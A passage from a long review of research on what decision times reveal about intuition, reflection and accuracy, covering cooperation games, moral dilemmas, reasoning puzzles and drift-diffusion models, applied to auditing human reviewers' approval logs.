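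Some decisions to give intermediate amounts may well take longer because a player who wants to give some of her money has to settle on a number. That can't explain why near-ties were also slow in the dictator game, where both answers took one press of a button.

In the fourth and fifth studies, Evans and colleagues found that conflict between self-interest and the wish to cooperate explained why some people took longer than others. When they increased this conflict experimentally, people took longer and gave less extreme amounts.

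In the last two studies they encouraged some people to rely on intuition and others to reflect. Encouraging intuition made people more cooperative, but it did not make their choices more extreme or change how conflicted they felt. If slow, intermediate choices came from reflection, encouraging intuition should have made them rarer. Evans and Rand add that changing how conflicted people feel changes how extreme their choices are, but not how much they cooperate on average.

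These studies support a separate role for intuition but are evidence against using response times to measure it. They are more persuasive on the second point because Rand still believed that intuition favours cooperation, and he gave up evidence that had supported his view. A researcher who thought the distinction between intuition and reflection was an illusion would have had an obvious reason to reject the time evidence.

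Conflict also depends on what people are used to. Evans and Rand report that Americans are quicker to cooperate with strangers, relative to refusing, than people from India, where cooperation between strangers is less common. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* combined four studies and found that players who did not yet know how their partners behaved cooperated 12.5% more quickly than they refused. From the second round on, when players had seen what the others did, the difference in speed depended on whether the group was cooperative.

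*Beliefs about others' intentions determine whether cooperation is the faster choice* reports on 46 people who made 100 decisions each. As with the ale and the bourbon, the rarer choice was slower. People cooperated only 21.2% of the time, and took 2.97 seconds to do so, against 2.65 seconds for selfish choices. Their decisions also took longer when the two options were worth about the same amount of money.

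Observers seem to know some of this already. According to Evans and Rand, they see people who cooperate slowly as conflicted or doubting, and trust them less than those who cooperate without hesitating. Observers who see only how long a decision took correctly expect fast decisions to be more extreme. They stop drawing these conclusions when something outside the person, such as a deadline, could explain the time. So an auditor might take a reviewer's delay as a sign of care, while a colleague could take it as a sign that the reviewer had doubts about the request, which would give little reassurance if the reviewer approved it anyway.

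### Moral dilemmas

A similar dispute arose over moral judgment. In a sacrificial dilemma, people judge whether it is right to kill one person to save several. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed that people reject the killing intuitively and need deliberate control to override that intuition and endorse the killing. On this view, judgments in favour of the sacrifice, which philosophers call utilitarian, should take longer. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay proposed instead that a judgment is slow when a person's moral leanings and the pull of the particular case nearly balance. Their analysis of 26 datasets favoured this explanation.

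Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, varied how tempting it was to kill one person to save others, while keeping the killing hands-on. In the least tempting story, sharks threaten five people who have fallen into an aquarium pool, and pushing in a bystander with a nosebleed would draw the sharks away. In more tempting ones, the victim is about to throw a grenade at five people, or carries an incurable virus into a packed stadium and will soon die anyway. Participants rated how right the killing was on a four-point scale and then rated how conflicted they had felt. The three studies had 100, 80 and 284 participants.

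People felt most conflicted about the cases in the middle of the range, although the least tempting case did not differ significantly from them. Those who answered "totally right" or "totally wrong" felt less conflicted than those who chose answers in between. In the shark case, people who leaned towards approving the sacrifice reported more conflict than those who rejected it, but in the grenade and virus cases they reported less. If approving the sacrifice always required overriding an intuition, those who approved should have felt more conflict in every case.

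The evidence about time is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Rosas and colleagues timed individual judgments only in the second study, with 80 students in Bogotá. Across all the cases, utilitarian judgments took no longer than others. They were slower in the shark case and faster in the grenade case, much as the price of giving changed which choice was faster in the public-goods game. But times did not follow the upside-down U. People who answered "totally right" were often slow although they reported little conflict, and the correlation between time and conflict was only 0.28, so most of the variation in time had other causes. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

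One reason might be that the timer covered only the second of two screens. Participants read the story on the first and gave their judgment on the second, so anyone who had made up her mind while reading about the sharks would have looked quick. The conflict ratings have a weakness too. People gave them just after their judgments, and someone who has just called a killing totally wrong may be reluctant to admit she was torn. So the moral studies are better evidence that people feel conflict than that conflict explains how long they take.

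### How quick is too quick for reflection?

These studies all compare one kind of choice with another, which leaves out how many seconds each took. In *Fairness is intuitive*, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues timed people in a dictator game and concluded that fairness was intuitive, because fair decisions took 38.4 seconds on average and selfish ones 48.5. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in a commentary on that article with the same title, use the number of seconds to make a logical objection.

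Myrseth and Wollbrant object that this is a reverse inference, which would hold only if the fair decisions had been too quick to involve deliberation. Researchers disagree on the exact limit, but a few seconds may be enough for conscious reflection, and more than thirty certainly are. Both averages are well above that, so the people who chose fairly could have deliberated a little less than those who chose selfishly.

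The fair choice could be faster and still be the product of reflection. Someone whose first impulse was selfish might think it over and decide to be fair, while another person keeps thinking and comes back to the selfish option. Cappelen's group included the time people spent reading the instructions, and Myrseth and Wollbrant note that reading itself requires some deliberation, so a person might have finished thinking before she reached the question.

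An auditor might be able to conclude from a half-second decision that the reviewer didn't have time to read the request, but can't conclude from a forty-second decision that she read it.

People may also decide quickly for reasons unrelated to intuition or strong preferences. In *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) argue that fast decisions contain more mistakes, which can look like generosity. In many public-goods games the most profitable contribution is at or near zero, so almost any mistake by a player who hasn't worked out the payoffs means giving too much. Recalde and colleagues used games in which the most profitable contribution lay elsewhere. When it was above the middle of the range, the usual result reversed, and faster players gave less than slower ones. People who decided quickly responded less to the incentives and made more mistakes.

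This seems to contradict the result from Zurich, where the faster half of the students responded more to the price of giving. The two groups of researchers used different games, and Krajbich and colleagues had dropped the students who misunderstood the rules, which probably removed many of the careless ones. A player may choose quickly because she knows what she wants or because she has not understood the question, and a researcher who has only the decision time can't tell which.

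### What experiments with deadlines add

Another way to find out what intuition favours is to impose a pace on people instead of recording the pace they choose. Rand, Greene and Nowak had also done this, giving some participants a time limit and priming others to think intuitively or reflectively. Krajbich and colleagues state that their results do not settle what such experiments show. Even if strength of preference determines how long people take, they could still have a leaning towards generosity that emerges under time pressure.

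Evans and Rand think intuition can make people more cooperative. They cite Rand's analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants, which found that encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation in games where refusing always pays more, but had no effect in games where cooperating could pay. Their explanation is that people learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, and apply the habit to a one-off game with strangers until they stop to work out that it doesn't benefit them there.

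But experimenters can't force people to decide in time, and in many of these studies a large share of participants missed the deadline. Excluding them may skew the sample towards people who find the choice easy, since they are more likely to be quick, while including them dilutes any effect. Evans and Rand report that two later studies avoided this problem by letting participants practise with the screen first, and that both found that deliberation reduced cooperation. Myrseth and Wollbrant also object that the median response under time pressure in the earlier experiments took between 6 and 13 seconds, depending on the study, which is long enough to think.

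The result also seems to depend on the game. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* compares two versions of a public-goods dilemma. When people decided in under five seconds, they contributed 13.5 percentage points more in one version than in the other. The gap was 3.8 points for decisions that took five to ten seconds, and too small to distinguish from chance for slower ones. So even if fast decisions were purely intuitive, people's intuitions would differ between versions of the same problem.

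A recorded time still doesn't show whether a reviewer deliberated carefully, because reviewers who approve requests at their own pace resemble the participants who were under no time pressure. Evans and Rand hold that such people's decision times mostly reflect how conflicted they were. They accept that decision times do give insight into intuition and deliberation in some domains, and Gordon Pennycook and colleagues have replied to Krajbich's group in defence of dual-process research. The games and dilemmas here also have no indisputably correct answer, whereas much of the evidence for a separate reflective kind of thinking comes from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

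## Can a long time still show that someone reflected?

In one puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, people read a description of Paul, who belongs to a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. The description makes him sound like a doctor, and they have to say which he is more likely to be. Researchers count "nurse" as correct because nurses are so much more common in the group, but most people answer "doctor".

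Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) used this kind of puzzle in their reply to Krajbich and colleagues. They agreed that calling an answer reflective because it came slowly is a mistake, which dual-process researchers call the labelling fallacy. But they objected that Krajbich and colleagues discussed only theories that rest on this fallacy, and so gave the impression that response times can't support any dual-process theory.

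### Comparing problems instead of answers

Pennycook and colleagues recommend comparing two versions of a problem instead of two answers to it. The numbers and the description suggest different jobs in one version and the same job in the other. In an experiment by Wim De Neys and a colleague, people who followed the description took about five seconds longer when the numbers contradicted it. People who went with the numbers were also slower on the contradictory version. Later studies found signs of conflict in other puzzles and with other measures, such as lower confidence.

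Pennycook and colleagues explain this with a three-stage model. A problem prompts more than one quick answer, the person may or may not notice that the answers conflict, and noticing the conflict starts a slower analysis.

But they admit that a sequential-sampling model also predicts that conflicting evidence slows people down, so they rely on a more detailed result. When the numbers were less extreme, such as 700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5, the conflict slowed people who followed the description less, but people who went with the numbers took as long as before. The researchers argue that anyone who goes with the numbers has to suppress the stereotype first, and the stereotype was equally strong in both cases. Some people who follow the description notice the conflict and others don't, and more of them miss it when the numbers are moderate.

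This is evidence against the simplest drift-diffusion model. In that model, a single running total combines the numbers with the description, so if the description usually decides the answer, weaker numbers should make the case clearer and speed up both answers. But in one experiment 81% of answers followed the description, so the times for the other answer came from a small group, where a real difference is easy to miss. The people who go with the numbers at 700 to 300 may also differ from those who do so at 995 to 5.

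Even if Pennycook and colleagues are right, their result doesn't help an auditor much. Many of the people who spent the extra five seconds gave the tempting answer anyway, just as a reviewer who has doubts about a request may still approve it.

### Does the right answer have to come slowly?

If we credit a slow right answer to reflection, we assume that the person could not have reached it quickly. In the standard account of these puzzles, quick thinking produces the tempting answer and only slow thinking can produce the right one. De Neys, a prominent dual-process researcher, calls this assumption exclusivity in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) and argues that the evidence for it is weak.

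The assumption that reflection takes longer had some support. In many studies, people who gave the supposedly reflective answer took longer and scored higher on tests of ability. Time limits, or a second task such as remembering a pattern, also made that answer rarer. But these restrictions often had a small effect. In one of the largest studies of such puzzles, they lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%.

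The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people answer each problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually under a tight deadline, while holding something else in memory, or both. Then they answer again, taking as long as they like. If reflection produced the right answers, people who ended up right should usually have started out wrong. De Neys reports that in his own studies with Bence Bago, and in those of several other groups, most people who ended up right had been right from the start. Researchers found the same pattern in moral dilemmas and money-sharing games. Some people did correct a wrong first answer, but this was less common.

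A defender of exclusivity can reply that people managed to deliberate a little before giving their first answer. De Neys answers that tighter deadlines and heavier memory loads generally left the results unchanged. He concedes that nobody can rule this out, because dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds count as deliberation, which makes exclusivity impossible to refute.

In these experiments, the total time a person took was a poor guide to how they reached the answer. Someone who knew the answer after three seconds and spent another twenty checking it would take as long as someone who needed all twenty-three seconds to find it.

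De Neys also criticises the usual account of slow thinking, in which it starts when the quick answer conflicts with the considered one. Suppose a reviewer's first impression is that a request is fine, but a careful reading would show that it isn't. If she starts reading carefully only when her impression conflicts with the result of a careful reading, she will never start. A third system to compare the two answers wouldn't help, since it would also need the considered answer first. If both kinds of thinking always ran side by side, people would waste effort on easy problems and couldn't trust a quick answer until slow thinking had finished.

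The three-stage model of Pennycook and colleagues avoids this circle because both of the conflicting answers are quick. But it makes careful thinking depend on a quick hunch that something is wrong, and a reviewer who knows little about shell commands may have no such hunch about a dangerous one.

### A model with a quick process and a slow one

The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer has proposed a compromise between the two camps, the dual-process diffusion model. It assumes that evidence builds up as in the drift-diffusion model, but through two processes, one intuitive and one deliberative. The intuitive process has the higher drift rate, so it finishes sooner and picks its answer more consistently. Chance determines which process produces the answer on a given occasion.

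Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024), in *Errors, Fast and Slow*, use a more general version, which assumes only that the intuitive process is faster and more consistent. The model's predictions depend on whether the two processes favour the same answer.

For example, suppose the intuitive process takes 10 seconds and picks its favourite answer 90% of the time, while the deliberative one takes 30 seconds and picks the right answer 80% of the time. Each produces half of the answers. These numbers are invented, and they give the following averages:

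| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both processes favour the right answer | 19.4 seconds (85% of answers) | 23.3 seconds (15%) |
| The intuitive process favours the wrong answer | 27.8 seconds (45%) | 13.6 seconds (55%) |

When the processes agree, 10 of every 100 answers are slow mistakes and 5 are quick mistakes, so mistakes are slower than right answers on average. When they conflict, 45 of every 100 answers are quick mistakes, so mistakes are faster.

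In an approval queue, a reviewer's habit of approving would be the intuitive process, and a bad request would create a conflict. He would then approve 90% of bad requests out of habit but only 20% after deliberating, so a 30-second approval would be good evidence of care. Defenders of dual-process theory could fairly cite this as a case where a long decision time shows reflection.

But the example assumes that habit always takes 10 seconds. If habit is a diffusion process, an obscure request can slow it down, and some of the 30-second approvals will also come from habit.

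The averages in the table also suggest that approvals of bad requests would be quicker than approvals of good ones (13.6 versus 19.4 seconds). Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani do not make that prediction in general. The prediction follows from their basic model, but it may fail if noticing a conflict takes extra time, which is plausible.

### What the 31 experiments show

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the model on data that other researchers had collected for other purposes, from 31 experiments with 2,792 people. In one, people had to lift the index finger when they saw a "1" and the middle finger when they saw a "2", while a hand on the screen lifted either the same finger or the other one. In another, people judged which of two American cities was larger, and the city they had heard of was sometimes the smaller one.

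The researchers tested four predictions in each experiment: conflict would lower accuracy, conflict would slow down right answers, mistakes would be faster than right answers under conflict, and mistakes would be slower than right answers under agreement. Of the 124 tests, 104 were significant at the 1% level. Nine were not significant even at the 10% level, and all nine concerned the speed of mistakes. This is more impressive than fitting a model afterwards, because the researchers could tell which trials involved conflict before looking at any times.

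The results don't establish that there are two processes, though, because one process with a starting-point bias makes the same four predictions. The careless reviewer who started 90% of the way to "approve" took 2.3 seconds on average to approve and 12.4 seconds to refuse. His mistakes are therefore slow on good requests, where the mistake is to refuse, and fast on bad ones, where the mistake is to approve. He is also less accurate on bad requests, and slower when he gets them right. In several of the experiments, people saw a cue in advance that indicated which answer was more likely, and that kind of information shifts a starting point. In others, such as the one with the fingers, a second process seems a more natural explanation. The results show that something besides the relevant evidence biases people towards an answer, but either an expectation or an intuition could do that.

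Most of these tasks were also quick. The reasoning puzzles might have been an exception, but the researchers used only people's first answers, which they had to give within three to five seconds. Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger (2020), in *Errors, fast and slow*, tested the model on decisions that took more than 30 seconds on average. They gave 95 people 20 problems about probability. In one, a company could hire a large agency that meets its deadlines 60% of the time, or two smaller ones that meet theirs 70% and 80% of the time. The two smaller agencies both meet their deadlines only 56% of the time, although the pair looks like the better choice.

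To adjust for reading time, Ludwig and colleagues divided each response time by the number of words in the problem. When intuition and calculation agreed, mistakes were slower than right answers, as the model predicts. On problems about group membership, wrong answers took 479 milliseconds per word and right answers took 412. Right answers were also slower under conflict than under agreement. But under conflict, mistakes were not reliably faster than right answers, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between types of problem.

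The conflict problems may simply have been harder. Ludwig and colleagues reply that difficulty should have slowed mistakes too, but mistakes took about as long under conflict as under agreement. This is a fair argument that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But the result doesn't fit the basic two-process model either, in which mistakes are much faster under conflict than under agreement (13.6 versus 23.3 seconds in the example). Extra time spent noticing the conflict might have cancelled the difference, but the model doesn't predict that it would.

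The most distinctive prediction about fast mistakes fared worst in the test that most resembles a reviewer reading a request. One study with 95 people isn't conclusive, but it gives an auditor little reason to think a slow approval came from a separate, more careful process.

### Times on the Cognitive Reflection Test

Researchers often use the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test to measure whether people resist a tempting answer. In its most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people must find the ball's price. Many answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. A common view is that people who get it wrong are "cognitive misers" who won't make the effort to think. If so, they should also answer quickly.

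Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 students on the test, leaving out anyone who already knew it. Students who took longer did get more questions right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. The median times for each kind of answer were:

| Question | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
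|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35 seconds | 19 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 100 machines making 100 widgets | 29 seconds | 24 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Lily pads that double in area every day | 28 seconds | 25 seconds | 51 seconds |

The difference in response time between right and tempting answers was significant only for the bat and ball. On the lily-pad question, the slowest students were those who gave a wrong answer other than the tempting one. Many of them probably tried to calculate something, though the question needs almost no calculation. If the pads double every day and cover the lake on day 48, they covered half of it on day 47. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels" because they spend a lot of effort on a method that doesn't work. On this question, students who answered faster tended to score better on the whole test.

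In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) compared problems instead of answers. They gave 158 students several pairs of questions matched in length, one with a tempting wrong answer and one without. In the easier version of the bat-and-ball question, one item costs 200 cents and a second brings the total to 290. The median time fell from 29 seconds to 17, and everyone whose times were analysed got it right. But when the researchers changed the numbers in the widget question so that no answer was tempting, the median time rose from 22 seconds to 37, because nobody could use a shortcut any more. Removing the tempting answer made one question quicker and the other slower, though dual-process theory can explain both changes.

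In this study, students who gave the tempting wrong answer were slower than those who got the question right, the opposite of what Stupple and colleagues found for the bat-and-ball question. Prior knowledge may explain part of this. More than three quarters of the students said they had seen at least one of the three original questions before, and those who knew more of them answered faster and scored higher. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also warn that each student answers a given question only once, so the comparison is between different people. The students who got it wrong may be slower in general.

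Experience can therefore help a reviewer decide both faster and better. An engineer who has seen a dangerous command before may refuse it at once, while a colleague who has never seen it may puzzle over it for a minute and then approve it.

### Can one process do both?

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked whether people who deliberate use a different process or the same process for longer. They had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times. Each time, the screen showed four experts' predictions about whether each stock would do well, along with how often each expert had been right. The researchers randomly assigned people either to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible or to reflect and take their time.

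They compared several models of how people might combine the predictions. In some, people follow a rule step by step, such as trusting the best expert who favours one stock over the other. In the main alternative, the experts and the stocks form a network in which each piece of evidence strengthens or weakens the others until the network settles on a consistent interpretation. The decision takes as long as the network takes to settle, so extra evidence that fits the rest can speed it up.

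People who were told to deliberate took substantially longer, felt they had decided more consciously, and made choices closer to the best use of the predictions. But the network model best described most people in both groups, and there was no sign that deliberation moved people towards step-by-step rules. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from differences between people, with those who had a stronger tendency to reflect making more rational choices in this kind of task.

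The result only shows which of the compared models fitted best, and the dual-process diffusion model was not among them. The task also put all the evidence in a small table. In a real review, deliberating often means looking for evidence that isn't on the screen, such as the contents of a script. A person can't find that evidence by thinking longer about what she already has.

The dispute over the number of processes matters less to an auditor. Forst and Glöckner's deliberating group took longer and did better, as one would want from a careful reviewer. The researchers could attribute this to the instructions because both groups faced the same kind of choice under otherwise similar conditions.

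### Thinking that defends a first answer

Even when a long time comes from slow, effortful thinking, the person may have spent it defending an answer she already had. The tempting wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test had median times of 19 to 25 seconds, far longer than it takes for "10 cents" to come to mind. Stupple and colleagues offer several explanations, all of which involve effort. Some students may have doubted the answer without knowing how to find a better one. Others may have tried to work it out, found it too demanding and fallen back on their first idea. And some may have spent the time finding reasons why their first idea was right.

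The best-known evidence for this last possibility comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

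Jonathan Evans argued in 1996 that people decide almost immediately which cards matter and then think mainly about those. In his experiment and later ones, people looked longer at the cards they went on to choose than at those they rejected. Evans and others took this to mean that people spent much of that time justifying a choice they had already made.

A person may look at a card for a long time because she hasn't decided about it, and then choose it because of what she works out. The time alone doesn't show whether the choice or the reasoning came first. Stupple and colleagues warn that tracking attention through mouse movements can distort times so badly that the results contradict those from eye tracking. They consider the evidence for justification extensive, but also cite a more nuanced reading of it.

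Looking for reasons to support a first answer can also expose a mistake. A reviewer who tries to explain why a request is safe may discover that she can't, and refuse it. But the experiments that asked for two answers suggest that people seldom correct a wrong first answer this way, at least in puzzles. If a reviewer's first impression is "approve", a longer decision time may mean only that she has found more reasons to approve.

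### What would have to stay the same

A difference in decision time could show a difference in reflection if an experimenter ruled out the other explanations. The two decisions would have to be about the same case, or about cases matched in length, difficulty and how strongly they tempted people towards a wrong answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues kept the word counts in each pair of questions within 10% of each other, and the times still differed for reasons besides reflection.

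The same person would have to make both decisions, or the experimenter would have to assign people to groups at random, because more capable people can be faster and more accurate. No participant should have seen the case before. To compare a person's mistakes with her correct answers, the experimenter would also need many decisions from her, including enough mistakes.

Forst and Glöckner came close to these conditions, and in their experiment longer decision times went with better choices. But they already knew which group they had asked to reflect, so they didn't have to infer reflection from the times. To find out whether someone changed her mind during the extra time or only defended her first impression, an experimenter would also need to know what that impression was, which is why some experiments ask for an answer at the start.

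An approval log usually has none of this. Different reviewers handle different requests, usually once each, and the log includes only their final answers.

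## Are slower decisions more accurate?

Giving people more time usually improves their decisions. But when people set their own pace, the slowest decisions are often no better than the quick ones, and sometimes worse. A manager therefore can't assume that a reviewer's slow approvals contain fewer mistakes. Both patterns can occur in the same person working on the same kind of case.

### Imposed time and chosen time

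The hard request from the earlier example has a drift rate of 0.5. Suppose the screen closes after a fixed time, and the reviewer has to give whichever answer the evidence favours at that moment. She is right 69% of the time after ten seconds, 84% after forty and 93% after ninety, because the real evidence adds up while much of the noise cancels out. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which a person who works faster on a given task makes more mistakes.

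If she can instead stop when she likes, with the boundaries 2 units apart, she is right 73% of the time overall. Her accuracy is the same whether she takes three seconds or a minute.

Suppose a person's evidence wanders for a minute before reaching the boundary for the right answer. The mirror image of that path takes just as long but ends at the wrong boundary. The path to the right answer is exp(2vb) times as likely as its mirror image, where v is the drift rate and b is the distance from the midpoint to either boundary. With v = 0.5 and b = 1, that is 2.7 to one. The formula doesn't include the path's length, so the odds of being right are the same for a three-second decision as for a one-minute decision.

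A fixed time limit ends a review regardless of what the reviewer has seen, so a longer limit gives her the advantage of more evidence. But if she decides when to stop, a long review means that the evidence remained inconclusive, which cancels that advantage.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, cite older experiments that fit this distinction. Under normal conditions, people's slower decisions were less accurate. When the experimenters rewarded speed, slower decisions were more accurate, perhaps because people under time pressure stop more or less at random, as if a clock had stopped them.

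### When caution changes during a decision

Accuracy stays at 73% only if the boundaries don't move. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki prove that, when a person starts out neutral and the cases are equally difficult, accuracy is unrelated to decision time if the boundaries are constant, falls with decision time if they move closer together, and rises with it if they move apart. On the hard request, a reviewer is right 62% of the time if the distance between the boundaries has shrunk by half when she stops, and 82% of the time if it has grown by half.

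Whether the boundaries should shrink depends on what a person knows in advance. An inspector who tests a batch of goods by Wald's method knows that the batch is either good or bad, and how much the two kinds differ. If her results are evenly balanced after fifty items, the balance can only be due to chance. She is in the same position as when she began, so she has no reason to accept weaker evidence than before.

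Someone choosing between two flats doesn't know whether one is much better than the other. If she still can't tell after a week of comparing them, they are probably about equally good. Choosing the worse one would then make little difference, and comparing them further would take time. So she should accept weaker evidence the longer she has been looking, until eventually she might as well choose at random.

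Fudenberg and colleagues find that a simple formula comes close to the best boundary when each moment of looking costs the same:

b(t) = b₀ / (1 + t/T)

Here b₀ is the starting distance, and T is the time she needs to learn as much about the options from the evidence as she knew beforehand. The distance falls to half of b₀ after T and to a third of it after 2T. If a reviewer facing the hard request started with b₀ = 1, her accuracy would be 73% for an immediate decision, 62% at T and 58% at 2T.

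People should spend longer choosing between two flats than between two lunches, even if the real difference in value happens to be the same. Flats vary more in value, so people can expect to gain more from finding out which is better.

The researchers do not prove that the exact best boundary always shrinks in this way, but they do prove that slower decisions are less accurate on average over the cases a person expects to meet, provided that her expectations are correct. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018), the version published three years later, keeps this condition. The researchers also show that any pattern of boundaries, including a widening one, is the best policy if the cost of time changes in a certain way. For example, a reviewer with a colleague waiting at her desk might reasonably decide on weak evidence, and demand more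 once the colleague has left.

*Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* (Bhui, 2019) tested whether people's decision boundaries, the amount of evidence they require before choosing, shrink over time. Each of 23 Caltech students made 200 judgments about clouds of dots in which some dots moved left, some moved right and the rest moved at random. Students earned money for every dot moving in the direction they chose, so a mistake cost almost nothing on the hard judgments, where the two groups were nearly equal. They took about four seconds per judgment and picked the better direction about two thirds of the time.

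A model with shrinking boundaries fitted most students' decisions better than one with constant boundaries. Both models matched the averages, but the constant one predicted more very slow decisions than the students made, as expected if they were cutting hopeless comparisons short. Bhui compared only models with few adjustable parameters, which limits how firmly he can conclude that the boundaries shrank. The students also knew in advance how the numbers of dots varied, and few people know this about the choices they face at work.

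Settling for less evidence on a hard comparison makes sense if the comparison is hard because the options are nearly equal. That is true of lunches and of Bhui's dots, but a dense line of code can be hard to judge because the reviewer doesn't understand it, even though one of the two answers deletes her files. If she still settles for less evidence when she is stuck, her slowest approvals will include some of the most dangerous ones.

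### Easy and hard cases in one log

Slow decisions can be less accurate overall even if nobody's caution changes, just as mixing easy and hard trials made mistakes slower than right answers in Ratcliff's theory. Suppose the careless reviewer gets equal numbers of the hard and easy requests from the earlier example, and his boundaries stay 2 units apart. He is right on 73% of hard requests and 98% of easy ones, whether he decides quickly or slowly. Of every 100 requests, he decides 46 easy and 33 hard ones within ten seconds, and takes longer on 4 easy and 17 hard ones. Hard requests make up a larger share of his slow decisions, so he is right in 88% of his quick decisions and 78% of his slow ones.

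Differences between people have the opposite effect. If he and the careful reviewer, whose boundaries are 3.7 units apart, both get only hard requests, she makes most of the slow decisions and is right more often. The same model gives these results:

| Decisions in the log | Right within ten seconds | Right after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Careless reviewer, hard and easy requests | 88% | 78% |
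| Both reviewers, hard requests only | 76% | 83% |
| Both reviewers, hard and easy requests | 91% | 87% |

In the last row, one reviewer is much more careful than the other, but slow decisions are still less accurate overall because the requests differ more than the reviewers do. If the requests were more similar, or the reviewers differed more in caution, slow decisions would be more accurate. An auditor who doesn't know how much the requests or the reviewers vary can't say in advance whether the long approvals in a log are the more accurate ones.

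### When a case isn't worth the time

So far, every reviewer has demanded the same amount of evidence for hard and easy requests. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) considers a person who can see how hard a case is and chooses how much evidence to demand accordingly. He finds that as cases get harder, accuracy always falls, but the average decision time first rises and then falls. People decide easy cases quickly because the answer is soon clear, and nearly hopeless ones quickly because finding the answer would take more time than it is worth.

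Suppose a reviewer starts out favoring neither answer, earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 0.01 points for every second she takes. The table gives her best policy for five levels of difficulty. The drift rates use the same scale as before, where the hard request had a rate of 0.5 and the easy one 2.

| Drift rate | Right answers | Average time | Average points after the cost of time |
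|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 62% | 6.0 seconds | 0.56 |
| 0.47 | 73% | 10.6 seconds | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 88% | 13.5 seconds | 0.75 |
| 1.14 | 95% | 10.4 seconds | 0.85 |
| 1.77 | 98% | 6.2 seconds | 0.92 |

She spends about six seconds on both the easiest and the hardest cases, though she is almost always right on the easiest and does little better than chance on the hardest.

In the middle row, stopping when she is 88% sure gives her an average of 0.75 points after the deduction for time. Stopping at 73% would take only 4.1 seconds but average 0.69 points, and waiting until 95% would take 24 seconds and average 0.71. On the hardest cases, reaching 88% would take her 75 seconds and leave her 0.13 points, while guessing at once would give her 0.5.

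All five times come from one formula, which combines Gonçalves's rule for when to stop with the earlier formula for the average decision time:

average time = L × tanh(L/2) / (2c × (L + sinh L))

Here c is the cost per second, L is the natural logarithm of the odds that she is right when she stops, and sinh is a function that grows roughly exponentially. At 88% accuracy, the odds are 7.4 to one and L is 2, so the average time is 13.5 seconds. As the cases get easier, L grows, and sinh L eventually outgrows everything else in the formula, so the time falls towards zero. The time also falls towards zero as L approaches zero, where she is barely better than chance. The average time is longest, 13.6 seconds, when her accuracy is about 86%.

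Gonçalves shows that the rise and fall extends beyond the drift-diffusion model to any case where gathering information takes effort and the time a person takes reflects how much effort she makes. She makes no effort when information is effortless to gather, because she learns everything without it, or when gathering it is extremely hard, because she gathers none. Her effort must therefore peak somewhere in between. Unusual assumptions about the effort required could produce more than one peak, but the commonly used ones give just one.

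The model with fixed caution predicts the opposite for hopeless cases. Its careless reviewer took about ten seconds on average over a request he could not judge at all, longer than over any other, whereas Gonçalves's reviewer would approve or refuse it almost immediately. Gonçalves acknowledges that his result assumes people can tell, at least to some extent, when a case is beyond them. A reviewer may know at a glance that she can't follow a page of shell commands. She is less likely to notice that she has misjudged a command that looks familiar, and then she has no reason to give up early.

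Ability has a similarly mixed effect on decision time. In an extension of the model, people choose how hard to work, and more able people find effort easier. They are always more accurate than less able people. They also decide faster in simple cases, but they take longer in very complex ones, where less able people give up sooner. Gonçalves compares this to an exam, where students who leave early tend to have done either much better or much worse than the others.

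Some evidence from schools fits this account. In *Faster ≠ Smarter*, children took longest over tasks whose difficulty was close to their own ability, though the researchers warn that the effects were small. In Gonçalves's model, a long decision time is a sign that the case was worth working on. That is more reassuring to an auditor than a sign of confusion, but the time depends on the case as much as on the reviewer.

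### Slow decisions depend less on the starting point

Slow decisions do have an advantage when people lean towards an answer before they begin. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematics and simulations, with no data from people, to study large groups whose members start with different leanings and gather evidence independently, each as in the drift-diffusion model. The first to decide are nearly always those who began closest to a boundary, and they choose the answer they already favoured, whether or not it is right.

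In one simulated group of 10,000, half the members began neutral and half began halfway to the wrong answer. The first member to decide chose the wrong answer. The last took about a thousand times as long and chose the right one.

The people who decide last choose as if they had started with no leaning toward either answer. When a person's evidence has wandered between the boundaries for a long time without reaching either, its position has almost nothing to do with where it began. With the values in this simulation, someone who starts halfway to the wrong answer is right 46% of the time on average, but 73% of the time if she is among the very last to decide. A neutral person with the same boundaries is also right 73% of the time, so a long decision time removes the effect of the initial leaning without making the person more careful.

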